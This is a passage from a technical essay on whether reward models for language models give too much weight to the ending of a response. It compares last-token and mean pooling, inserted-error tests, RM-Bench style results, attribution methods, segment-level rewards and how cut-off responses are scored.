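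Skimming could also affect the training data. If annotators overlook early errors, a reward model that gives those errors little weight is predicting their choices accurately. Its sensitivity to endings would come from the data but still be unwarranted.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ in what should happen to ending sensitivity when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

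| Change | If pooling is the cause | If the data are the cause | If endings deserve the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pooling, same data | It shrinks or reverses | It stays about the same | It stays where conclusions matter |
| Other data, same pooling | It mostly stays | It follows the place where the training pairs differ | It stays if the labels reflect real quality |
| Equally serious flaw moved within a list | The late flaw costs more | The result depends on the training pairs | Both flaws cost the same |

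If the preference data cause the bias, two reward models with the same architecture but different data could have opposite biases. This happened with search models when Yu and colleagues trained them on answers from different parts of an article. If most of the signal in the datasets that Qi and colleagues used really does come early, reward models trained on them might even penalise early flaws more than late ones.

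If endings deserve extra weight, ending sensitivity should vary with the task. It should be high for maths problems, where the final answer decides whether the response is right, and close to zero for lists of capital cities. It would be hard to use this argument to defend a reward model that penalised late errors equally heavily in both.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Annotators may have good reason to judge maths solutions by the final answer, and a reward model trained on their choices may wrongly give endings the same weight in lists and essays. If so, adding training pairs that differ only in an early flaw should reduce the bias. If the bias persisted after many such pairs but disappeared under mean pooling, the more likely cause would be computing the reward from the last hidden state.

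## Whether the place of an error changes its effect on the score

Huang and colleagues ran a test similar to the one with the capital cities, but on far longer responses. They drew 100 instructions at random from Long-form RewardBench, their collection of long responses for testing reward models, and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each response and inserted a false or harmful passage into one and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the other. A model gets the pair right if it ranks the copy with the true or harmless passage higher, so guessing would score 50%.

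The number of insertion points grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 per instruction. With 100 instructions and two kinds of error, the test had 7,200 pairs.

Huang and colleagues tested two models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the reward model that Nadaf analysed, scores each copy from its last token. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, served as a generative judge, meaning it wrote its verdict as text.

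The Skywork model caught more errors near the end of a response, and the length of the response made little difference. GPT-4o did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally did worse on longer ones. It caught errors at the beginning and end more often than errors in the middle.

### How much the inserted errors prove

This is the most direct evidence that late errors affect the score more than early ones in a reward model with last-token pooling. The design is also good because the sound copy controls for any general tendency to score additions near the end higher.

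The errors may not have been equally serious at every position, though. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to fit the text around it, so one near the end could contradict the response's conclusion. The safety pairs are better evidence because the harmful passages came from a predefined set of phrases.

Accuracy is also not the same as ending sensitivity, which compares how far the score falls. Suppose the penalties for errors at one position follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The model gets a pair right whenever the penalty is above zero, so

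accuracy = Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.5, accuracy is 84%. Halving the average penalty lowers it to 69%, but so does doubling the spread. An early passage has more text after it to affect, so accidental differences in wording between the two copies might well add more noise there. On the other hand, a model could penalise late errors twice as heavily as early ones and still get nearly every pair right at both positions. The raw score gaps would distinguish these cases.

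The test can't identify the cause either, because it covered only one classifier, with one pooling rule and one set of training data. Huang and colleagues blame the training pairs, but they didn't train a model on other pairs to check.

The small effect of length suggests that the last state doesn't lose detail simply because it has to summarise more tokens. If it did, a single error should be much harder to notice in 8,000 tokens than in 2,000. The small effect also suggests that the favoured region grows with the response. If the model caught 90% of errors in the last 1,000 tokens and 70% elsewhere, its average would fall from 80% for responses of 2,000 tokens to 72.5% for responses of 8,000. An advantage for the last tenth or so of the text, like the one Chowdhury measured in a pretrained model, wouldn't cause this decline. But Huang and colleagues only call the classifier more robust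 to length than GPT-4o, so its accuracy could still drop modestly as responses get longer.

Other reward models do perform poorly on long inputs. *LongRM* (2025) found that strong reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy once the context exceeded 4,000 tokens. When that context includes long source material, such as the record of a research task, the model has to check a response against distant text. In the inserted-error test, the model could often recognise a harmful phrase without checking it against other text.

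There is also an argument for the opposite pattern, that early insertions should do more damage. *EmoRAG* (2025), a paper on how small symbols disrupt chatbots that search for documents, points out that inserting text near the start shifts the position of every later token, while inserting it at the end shifts nothing before it. The shift matters most for models that add a fixed vector for each position. Llama models, including the one Skywork is built on, instead encode the distance between tokens, which stays the same for any two tokens after the insertion. Both copies in the inserted-error test also contain an added passage, so most of the shift cancels.

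### The weak middle of generative judges

GPT-4o's difficulty with the middle of a response is common in language models. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents and divided each document into three parts. The models were best at finding errors in the last part, second best in the first and worst in the middle.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) tested the position of a single passage more strictly. It kept nine favourable film reviews in a fixed order and put one negative review in each of the ten possible positions. In all four model sizes, the negative review influenced the answer more when it came first or last, most clearly in the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Because the reviews are separate items, this is closer to order bias, like the effect Fein and colleagues found from reordering answer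 options, than to sensitivity to the ending of a single response.

A generative judge also starts its verdict after reading all the text, yet GPT-4o caught early errors better than middle ones. Judging from the end of the input therefore doesn't necessarily make early errors harder to catch. However, the comparison with Skywork is imperfect. If GPT-4o saw both copies in one prompt, as it did when choosing between responses in the main benchmark, the end of the first copy was thousands of tokens away from the verdict. The two models also differ in size and training, so we can't attribute their different patterns to the scoring head alone.

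### Errors in reasoning

Huang and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of the inserted-error test because an inserted mistake would break the logic of what follows. Their main benchmark does include reasoning tasks, as pairs of maths solutions, only one of which reaches the right answer. The solutions average about 6,000 tokens. The Skywork model picked the right one in 68.6% of pairs, and most other classifiers scored around 70%.

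Giving extra weight to the ending doesn't help a model much on this task if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though the label depends only on the final answer. Huang and colleagues think classifiers do poorly because they score a solution without working through it in writing. They point to generative models, which can do this and reached accuracies of up to 90%.

The advantage depends heavily on the model and on how it judges, as these accuracies on the reasoning pairs show (in percent):

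| Generative judge | Scoring each solution separately | Choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.4 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 70.3 |

Only Gemini scored far above the best classifier, which reached 78.7%. When the judges had to score one solution at a time, as a classifier does, all six did worse than the Skywork model. Part of the drop comes from ties, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Generative judges often give two solutions the same score, which classifiers almost never do.

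Knowing the answer can also change where a judge places the mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors tried to name the first wrong step in 107 flawed chains of reasoning. Without the answer, they failed to locate any error in 38.3% of cases, named the right step in 26.1% and named a later one in 20.9%. With the answer, they failed to locate any error in 16.5%, named the right step in 37.9% and named a later one in 34.7%. Late identifications rose partly because the monitors flagged more errors, but even among the cases where they named a step, the share that was too late grew from about 34% to 42%. The monitors seem to have learned from the answer that something was wrong, but not where it started.

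### Adding the same material at the end or inside

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found almost no effect of position, but it used a very different kind of reward. A language model checks the response against a list of criteria and returns true or false for each one. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight.

For example, one user asks about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The checklist for this question has 32 criteria with a combined weight of 233. Describing whiplash or neck strain as a common injury has a weight of 7, so it should earn 7/233, or about 3 points out of 100, wherever it appears in the response.

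The researchers took answers a model wrote before reinforcement learning and added the same material either at the end or inside the text. They compared cases where the two versions were similar in length. In medicine, the reward rose by 41.4 points with the material at the end and 40.3 with it inside. In science, it rose by 19.5 and 18.4. For the paper's own reward, which groups related criteria and requires all of them to hold, the corresponding figures were 48.8 and 52.1 in medicine and 28.9 and 28.5 in science.

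In writing and dialogue, the versions with the material integrated into the response scored 4 to 12 points higher. They were also 14% to 17% longer, which could explain the whole difference. In an earlier comparison, the appended material was much longer than the integrated material, and the gaps between fields were as wide as 31 points. Those gaps disappeared when the amounts were similar, which shows how easily an effect of length can be mistaken for an effect of position.

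The evidence is thin, with only 35 usable cases in medicine and 108 in science. The researchers also matched the versions after writing them, and only 12% to 36% of prompts allowed both kinds of addition. More importantly, the judge has no last-token head, and the experiment added rewarded material instead of errors. The findings make a universal preference for endings less likely but don't contradict the result for Skywork.

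The position of information can affect the quality of a response, so a reward should not always ignore it. In one response to an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Putting it in the first line would serve the user much better, but a reward that only checks whether the advice is present would give both versions the same score.

### What attribution can add

Attribution methods divide a score among the tokens of a response. If they were reliable, researchers could check, without editing the text, whether the last few sentences receive an unusually large share.

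An early example comes from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took the attention weights of the final token in the reward model's last layer, averaged them over the layer's attention heads (units that each compute their own weights), and rescaled them to add up to one over the response. Token i then receives

credit_i = α_i · r

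where α_i is its weight and r is the score. If a response scores 2.0 and its closing sentence gets 40% of the attention, that sentence receives 0.8.

Chan and colleagues tried to speed up reinforcement learning by dividing the reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, so that every token got feedback. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training rose from 5.78 with the usual method to 6.55 with theirs. But dividing the reward equally among the tokens gave 6.44, so most of the gain came from frequent feedback rather than from the attention weights. On film reviews, the equal division reached only 6.60, compared with 7.21 for the usual method and 8.32 for the attention weights. The weights evidently contain useful information, but this doesn't make them a measure of how much each token affects the score.

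Attention weights don't reliably show how much each token affects the score. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector of information from the token. A token with half the attention contributes nothing directly if its vector is irrelevant to the score, while a token with 5% can contribute a lot. By the last layer, each token's vector also includes information from earlier text. In the Fibonacci example, the final token might attend strongly to the 34 because the vector there reflects the wrong number in seventh place. An attention map would then highlight the ending even though the early mistake was affecting the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so a good sentence and a bad one in the same response get credit with the same sign, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

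Nadaf's experiments give another reason for caution, because they suggest that much of the relevant information may have moved between tokens long before the last layer, where Chan and colleagues looked. On one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the Skywork model's last three feed-forward steps contributed the most to the score (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but replacing their outputs with those from the other response changed almost nothing. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward step moved the score by 30.3. On a pair that differed in correctness, swapping attention steps near the middle of the network had the largest effects. Nadaf tested only one pair for each quality, and because each swap replaced a step's output at all positions at once, the swaps can't show whether the beginning or end of the response mattered more.

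Replacing individual tokens comes closer to a causal test. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a token's effect as

I_i = R(E) − R(E with token i replaced by padding)

where E is the sequence of token vectors and R is the reward model. The result can be positive or negative. However, if a response gives its answer both at the start and at the end, removing either one may hardly change the score, so both would look unimportant. The padding also creates text unlike anything the model saw in training.

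*RED* (2024) instead credits each token with the change in the reward model's output at that token. This is a poor way to test whether an ordinary reward model is sensitive to the end of a response, because the model's outputs at earlier tokens have no clear meaning. In the short summary from the first section, the output jumps by 2.07 points at the closing question mark, but we can infer very little from that jump about how much the question mark affects the final score.

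For generative judges, *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how a small change to each token's vector would alter the probability of the verdict. It then converts the estimates into positive shares that add up to one, so the results no longer show whether a token helped or hurt.

Conclusions often come at the end of a response, so even if a perfect attribution method assigned a large share of the score to the final sentences, the cause could be either their content or their position.

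## What happens when the pooling is changed

Another way to test whether pooling matters is to train the same reward model twice with different pooling rules. Miao and colleagues did this with three open language models, Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained two reward models from each, one scoring the state at the last token and the other scoring the average state. Both used the same loss, the same type of scoring network and the same training pairs, which came from HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons of responses to real-world prompts.

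Some of the largest differences were in the Hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response has the more attractive style. Their meaning depends on how RM-Bench builds its comparisons.

### How RM-Bench separates content from style

Many tests of reward models pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, avoided this by having GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, right and wrong. For chat questions, they prompted it to put factual errors into a good response, and human annotators checked that the errors were really there. For maths and code, they drew several responses to each prompt and kept one right and one wrong, using known answers and software tests to tell them apart. In the safety part, one response refuses and the other complies, and the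 right choice depends on whether the request is actually harmful. (The harmful responses came from an uncensored Llama model, since GPT-4o would refuse.)

Every response comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual answer, which is detailed and has Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that to make a short one. In the chat part, the correct responses average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the short version.

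Three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one give nine comparisons per prompt:

| Right response | Wrong one is short | Wrong one is detailed | Wrong one has Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that judged only content would have about the same accuracy in all three categories. One that judged only style would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal (by guessing) and 0% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, explains that a model that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

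Liu and colleagues give an example with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. It gave 4.48 to a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement". With a closing clause added about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the incorrect version scored 4.66. The clause made the response longer and also changed its ending, so the example doesn't show which of the two raised the score.

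### Last-token and mean pooling on the same model

Miao and colleagues report these accuracies on RM-Bench, in percent:

| Base model | Pooling | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 86.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 93.6 | 74.3 | 35.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 91.5 | 75.3 | 41.4 | 69.4 |
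| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 79.4 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 54.7 |

With Qwen3-8B, mean pooling raised accuracy by 8.8 points on Hard and lowered it by 7.1 on Easy and 1.7 on Normal, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. It made the model less dependent on style but no better at telling right responses from wrong ones. Relying less on style helps when style favors the wrong response and hurts when it favors the right one. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern with smaller changes and a slight overall gain. With Phi, mean pooling was worse on both Normal and Hard. All six models did worse than guessing on Hard.

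When the styles matched, the Qwen3-8B model with last-token pooling ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. It therefore detected many of the errors, and it did badly on Hard partly because it gave more weight to style. Miao and colleagues think last-token pooling does badly there because it misses subtle errors spread through a response, but that can't be the whole explanation.

The results by subject don't fit the pooling argument well either. If the last token is especially good at picking up final answers, last-token pooling should have its biggest advantage in maths. It was ahead by 4.4 points with Phi but by only 0.6 with Qwen3-8B, and it was 0.4 behind with Qwen3-4B. On safety, mean pooling was ahead by 5.0 and 2.7 points with the two Qwen models but behind by 6.4 with Phi. Miao and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Mean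 pooling was slightly ahead there with all three models, by the equivalent of one, two and six pairs out of 350.

Another complication is that the average in these models includes the prompt. For a prompt of P tokens and a response of R tokens, it is

z = (P · p̄ + R · r̄) / (P + R)

where p̄ is the mean state over the prompt and r̄ the mean state over the response. The causal mask makes p̄ identical for both responses, but its share of z shrinks as the response gets longer. RM-Bench's chat prompts average 31 tokens, so the prompt makes up about 44% of the average for a short response and 7% for one with Markdown. The averaged vector therefore contains a clue to length, and averaging over the response alone might give different results.

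Training data and the choice of base model seem to matter at least as much as pooling. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped RM-Bench's leaderboard in 2024, reads the last token, yet it scored 46.6% on Hard, higher than all three of Miao and colleagues' models with mean pooling.

Miao and colleagues did not move evidence from one part of a response to another in their experiments, so a model could improve on Hard without becoming more or less sensitive to endings.

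### Letting the model choose how to pool

Miao and colleagues' own design, AdaJudge, combines several kinds of pooling and adjusts the mix for each input. Before any pooling, it passes the hidden states through a few extra transformer blocks (two for Phi, three for the Qwen models). The reason for this refinement is that pretraining shaped the original states for predicting the next word, not for comparing responses. If H⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the states after block k, the refined states are

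H̃ = Σ_k α_k H⁽ᵏ⁾

A small network computes the weights α_k, which add up to one, from the average of the original states. The later blocks can therefore get more weight when an input needs more processing.

AdaJudge then pools the refined states in three ways, using the last token, the mean over the response alone, and attention pooling. Each pooled vector goes to its own scoring network. A router, which is another small network, looks at the three vectors and the average state of the prompt, and decides how much each score should count:

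r = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A

For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and scores of 1, 2 and −1 give a reward of 0.9. Training uses a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives more emphasis to pairs that are difficult for the model and pairs where the annotators strongly preferred one response. It also penalises the router for relying almost entirely on one kind of pooling.

AdaJudge had the best overall accuracy with every base model. On RM-Bench it beat the better of the two simple designs by 1.8 points with Phi, 1.4 with Qwen3-4B and 3.8 with Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench the gains were 3.7, 2.0 and 2.6 points. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 71.1% on RM-Bench, just above the 70.5% scored by a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters.

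With Phi, however, accuracy on Hard fell from 34.7% with last-token pooling to 21.1% with flexible pooling, while Easy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% and Normal from 60.2% to 66.0%. The model with flexible pooling judged content better when the styles matched, but style also influenced it much more, so flexible pooling does not protect against style bias.

AdaJudge adds refinement as well as new pooling, so its gains could come from either. Miao and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen3-4B (accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent):

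| Pooling | Refinement | Maths | Safety | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | 61.0 | 85.8 | 41.4 | 69.4 |
| All three with router | No | 68.7 | 84.7 | 39.6 | 69.8 |
| Mean | Yes | 68.0 | 77.0 | 34.8 | 67.4 |
| Attention | Yes | 68.0 | 81.4 | 38.7 | 69.5 |
| All three with router | Yes | 68.9 | 84.5 | 43.7 | 70.8 |

Letting the model choose how to pool helped little by itself. Without refinement, the router scored only 0.4 points higher than plain mean pooling on RM-Bench and did worse on JudgeBench (62.6% against 64.0%).

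Refinement also reversed the earlier result on safety, where mean pooling had led last-token pooling by 85.8% to 80.8% but now trailed it by 77.0% to 84.7%. Mean pooling lost its advantage on Hard too, because its score with refinement, 34.8%, was slightly below last-token pooling's score without it. In maths, refinement improved both methods, but mean pooling gained more and ended up three points ahead.

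Miao and colleagues suggest that the extra blocks spread local evidence, such as a mistake in one step, across many tokens, so averaging can capture it. That could explain the maths result but not the drop in safety. With the same base model and preference data, adding a few layers changed which pooling rule did better. The effect of mean pooling in one reward model may therefore not carry over to another built on a different network.

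### What the router's weights mean

On average, the router gave the last-token score a fairly small weight in every subject. It gave more weight to attention pooling for maths and code, and to mean pooling for safety. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the last state is generally not enough once a model can use the other states directly.

A small weight doesn't necessarily mean a small influence. Suppose the last-token score has a weight of 0.1 and differs by 6 points between two responses, while the mean-pooling score has a weight of 0.5 and differs by 0.8 points. The last-token score then contributes 0.6 to the gap and the mean-pooling score 0.4. Attention pooling can also put much of its own weight on the last token. On safety, the router's weights favoured mean pooling, but last-token pooling did better when Miao and colleagues tested each alone on the refined states.

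They also measured how well each pooled vector separates good responses from bad ones inside AdaJudge. For each pair, they took the difference between the two pooled vectors and compared its direction with the direction that raises the score fastest:

cos(∇_z r, z₊ − z₋)

A value near 1 means the preferred response differs from the other in just the way the model rewards. Refinement raised this value for mean and attention pooling but left it flat or lowered it for last-token pooling. The extra blocks therefore seem to make useful evidence available in more places rather than concentrate it at the end.

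### When the last token does better

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage for the last token. They left Llama-2-7B unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They used a weighted combination of the classifiers as the reward for best-of-N sampling. Two other models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, then classified each selected response as safe or unsafe.

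The table gives the percentage of selected responses that Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe, so lower is better.

| Prompts | No selection | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 32.5 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2 | 17.7 | 43.4 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 16.4 | 9.5 | 13.2 |

On the Anthropic prompts, selecting by the averaged states was barely better than not selecting at all, and on Salad-Bench it was worse. Measured by MD-Judge, selecting by the last token did better than selecting by the average on all four sets. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information.

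This is the opposite of the safety result for Miao and colleagues' two simple Qwen models. One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues trained the language model along with the scoring network, so the states at all positions could adapt to being averaged, while Deng and colleagues had to use the pretrained states unchanged. That can't be the only factor, because Phi did better on safety with the last token even after training. The experiment also gives little evidence about endings in particular, since an unsafe passage could be anywhere in a response and the last state would still have to reflect it.

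*Silence the Judge* (2026) also found that the last token worked best, this time in reasoning. Its method trains models without an external judge by rewarding solutions according to how their hidden states cluster. Using the last token's state gave accuracies of 61.25%, 73.88% and 82.34% for Qwen3 models of three sizes. Using the mean state lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points, and a weighted average over preselected key tokens did even worse. The method used no human preferences, so these results are limited evidence about ordinary reward models.

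In *You Only Judge Once*, switching from the last token to mean pooling made almost no difference to a reward model that handles text, images and video. When trained on 73,000 examples, the model averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks with the last token and 64.6% with mean pooling. Three ways of combining each response's first and last states scored between 62.7% and 63.4%. Other design choices mattered more; for example, changing the activation function (a simple nonlinear step) in the scoring network lowered the average by as much as 4.3 points.

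This result also suggests that scoring a response from an ordinary last word is not a serious handicap. The model uses the state at the last token of the response itself, just before a separator, rather than at an EOS token, and mean pooling did not easily beat it. However, this model reads several responses in one pass, and a model that scores them separately might behave differently.

### Adding up scores from parts of a response

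Because mean pooling with a linear head amounts to scoring every token and averaging, one can also ask whether averaging is the right way to combine the scores. The same problem comes up with scores for the steps of a maths solution. Suppose a reward model scores each segment of three responses to a medical question:

| Response | Segment scores | Sum | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | Five at 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
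| Padded but sound | Twelve at 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long, with one dangerous dose | Nineteen at 1 and one at −2 | 17 | 0.85 | −2 |

Summing the segment scores ranks the short response last, even though its segments score higher on average than the padded response's. Taking the mean corrects that but still ranks the dangerous response first. The flaw in that response lowers one of its 20 segments by 3 points, which lowers the mean by only 3/20 = 0.15. In a response of five segments, the same flaw would lower the mean by 0.6. Only taking the lowest segment score ranks the dangerous response last.

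More fundamentally, sums depend on where zero is on the scoring scale. Adding 0.5 to every segment's score would raise every mean by 0.5 and change no comparisons. But with sums, a response with ten more segments than its rival would gain 5 points on it. Sums therefore favour long responses when scores are typically positive and short ones when they are typically negative, as log-probabilities are.

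None of these rules depends on position, so a score of −2 has the same effect in the second segment as in the nineteenth. Such a reward model could still be sensitive to endings if it gave flaws lower scores when they came late.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, compared rules for pooling token scores on real medical questions. The scores came from models they had trained with DPO, and were either each token's log-probability or its difference from the log-probability under an earlier model. They argue that sums depend too much on length and that means work less well because the first word of a sentence is always hard to predict. They recommend Bot-20, the average of the 20 lowest token scores.

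No pooling rule was best in every version. Across the eight versions, the sum picked the better response 61% to 63% of the time, the mean 51% to 63%, and Bot-20 57% to 66%. The sum beat the mean in seven versions and was the best rule in four, while Bot-20 was best in three. Leaving out the first words of sentences raised or lowered the mean's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so including those words probably wasn't its main weakness. The sum may do well partly because its length bias happens to match the test pairs.

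Using the single lowest token was the worst rule in seven of the eight versions. A token can have a low probability because it is wrong or because it belongs to a rare medical term. To separate these cases, Xu and colleagues compare the least likely token in a term with the average for its sentence. In a false statement that a certain drug is a surfactant, the drug's name scored −19.41 and the sentence averaged −1.13, a drop of 18.28. In a correct sentence about ulcerative colitis, the figures were −3.40 and −1.70, a drop of 1.70. This check can locate a suspicious claim anywhere in a response.

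Response length also affects Bot-20. If one token in 100 is unusually improbable for harmless reasons, a 200-token response has about two such tokens and a 2,000-token response has about 20. Those 20 could account for the longer response's whole score.

Liu and colleagues also compared last-token scores with summed scores, using models trained on four preference datasets. The last-token scores came from ordinary reward models, and the summed scores were the implicit rewards of DPO models, which add up one term per token. The implicit rewards were more accurate on RM-Bench in every comparison, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models did better only on maths and code, but the two results are compatible because those subjects make up half of RM-Bench's average. When Liu and colleagues left out the reference model, so that the score was just the response's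 log-probability, accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points.

### Rewards for segments

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) shows that averaging scores across a response can make a reward model worse. A model that averaged the head's raw outputs over all sentences scored 40.1%, compared with 44.0% for an ordinary reward model. The paper's preferred design instead takes a weighted sum of the differences between successive outputs. Without the weights, the differences would add up to the final output minus the starting value, as Nikulkov's token effects do, and the model would again be scoring the end of the response.

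*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter pieces, typically of three to seven words. A new segment starts wherever a language model's prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, as often happens between phrases. The reward model scores each segment, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two responses' average segment scores. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, where the preferred responses seemed better throughout, and they warn that other datasets may need a different rule.

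They then trained Phi3-mini, a small chatbot, with PPO using several kinds of reward. The table shows its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its average response length.

| Reward during training | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.89 | 1,473 |
| Ordinary reward model, one score at the end | 27.05 | 2,164 |
| Segment model, one averaged score at the end | 27.15 | 2,079 |
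| Segment model, a reward for each segment | 31.05 | 2,257 |
| Ordinary reward model, its output at each segment | 14.39 | 691 |

As a single score for the whole response, the average over segments was no better than the usual last-token score. The gain came from giving the chatbot feedback on each segment. Using an ordinary reward model's outputs at each segment made the chatbot worse than it was before training, as one would expect of outputs that the loss never trained. (Training every position to predict the final score is another way to make them usable.)

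Position matters in this design because PPO adds up the segment rewards, which brings back the problem of where zero is. Yin and colleagues found that the average and spread of the rewards depend on how far into the response a segment comes. If p is that position as a fraction of the whole, they estimate

Mean(p) = w_μ log p + b_μ and Std(p) = w_σ log p + b_σ

They then subtract the mean for that position from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. When they used one mean and standard deviation for all positions instead, the win rate fell from 31.05% to 17.34% and responses became longer. When they used the mean and standard deviation of final segments only, the win rate was 20.30%.

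The typical reward for a segment therefore changes over the course of a response, even when the model scores every part. This could reflect how people write, since opening and concluding phrases do different jobs, so it isn't evidence that the model is more sensitive to endings. One could test for that sensitivity by moving a wrong item to different positions in a list and comparing the rewards. A model that scores each segment would also show whether the penalty falls on the wrong item or on the segments after it.

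## What happens to the score when a response is cut short

Reward models often have to score unfinished text. A chatbot in training can hit its length limit before it finishes, and some search methods score several half-written responses so that they can continue only the best one. There are three ways to get a number in these situations:

- Give the reward model the full response but read its output partway through.
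- Cut the response, add an EOS token and read the output there.
- Cut the response, add nothing and read the output at the last remaining word.

Because of the causal mask, the reward model's output at token 200 of a long response is the same as its score for that response cut after token 200 with nothing added. People read the output partway to predict how good the finished response will be, but they score a cut-off response to find out how good it is as it stands.

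The score can depend heavily on the EOS token. For the short summary in the first section, cutting off only that token would have lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.24. Cutting off the closing question mark as well would have lowered it to −1.83.

*The N+ Implementation Details* calls the reward of a response without an EOS token "undefined", because the loss trains only the output at that token. The reward model still produces a number for such a response. In all the reward models the paper examined, the outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. A cut-off response will therefore tend to score badly because of how the model was trained, rather than because of any flaw in the text.

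Adding an EOS token avoids this problem, because the head then scores the kind of state it was trained on. The text is still unusual, since most responses in preference data presumably don't stop mid-sentence, but the score can at least be interpreted as how good the response would be if it ended there. Software that applies a chat template may add the EOS token automatically, so researchers can get this kind of score without meaning to.

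One could separate the effect of the missing EOS token from that of the missing text by scoring a response whole and cut short, each with and without the token. Comparing the whole response's scores with and without the token would show the token's effect, and comparing the whole and cut versions, both with the token, would show the effect of the missing text.

### Penalties for not finishing

When a response has no EOS token, RLHF implementations usually ignore the reward model and assign a constant score. In *The N+ Implementation Details*, the language model generates 53 tokens for each summary, and the software discards everything after the first EOS token. If there isn't one, the summary gets −1 whatever it contains. The paper suggests that OpenAI's original summarisation project probably did the same, because the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended with an EOS token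 within the limit.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much harsher constant, such as −10, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. None of the other open-source projects in its comparison had this kind of penalty, so they presumably trained their chatbots on the reward model's score at the last word of a cut-off response.

The size of the constant matters. Reference summaries average zero on the scale in *The N+ Implementation Details*, so −1 is slightly worse than a typical reference, but a finished summary can score lower. In one example from the paper, the model before reinforcement learning wrote a sensible one-sentence summary, ended it properly and scored −3.42. Under the −1 rule, it would have scored higher if it had never finished. A constant of −10 makes this much less likely.

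The problem also arises when the reward doesn't come from a scoring head. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that hits the token limit, on the grounds that nobody can reliably grade an incomplete run against a list of criteria. A finished run with an empty reasoning trace loses 0.6, so if it earned nothing from the criteria, it would score lower than a run that was cut off.

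Some responses are cut off because of a bug in the training code. Many projects also use the EOS token for padding, so code that masks out the padding masks out the EOS token too. The chatbot then never learns to stop, which is why *The N+ Implementation Details* recommends a separate padding token.

A constant penalty makes the reward depend heavily on a single final token, and would do so just as much with mean pooling. It also hides the scoring head's weakness, because once the chatbot has learned to finish in time, the head rarely scores a response without an EOS token.

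### Length limits in reasoning training

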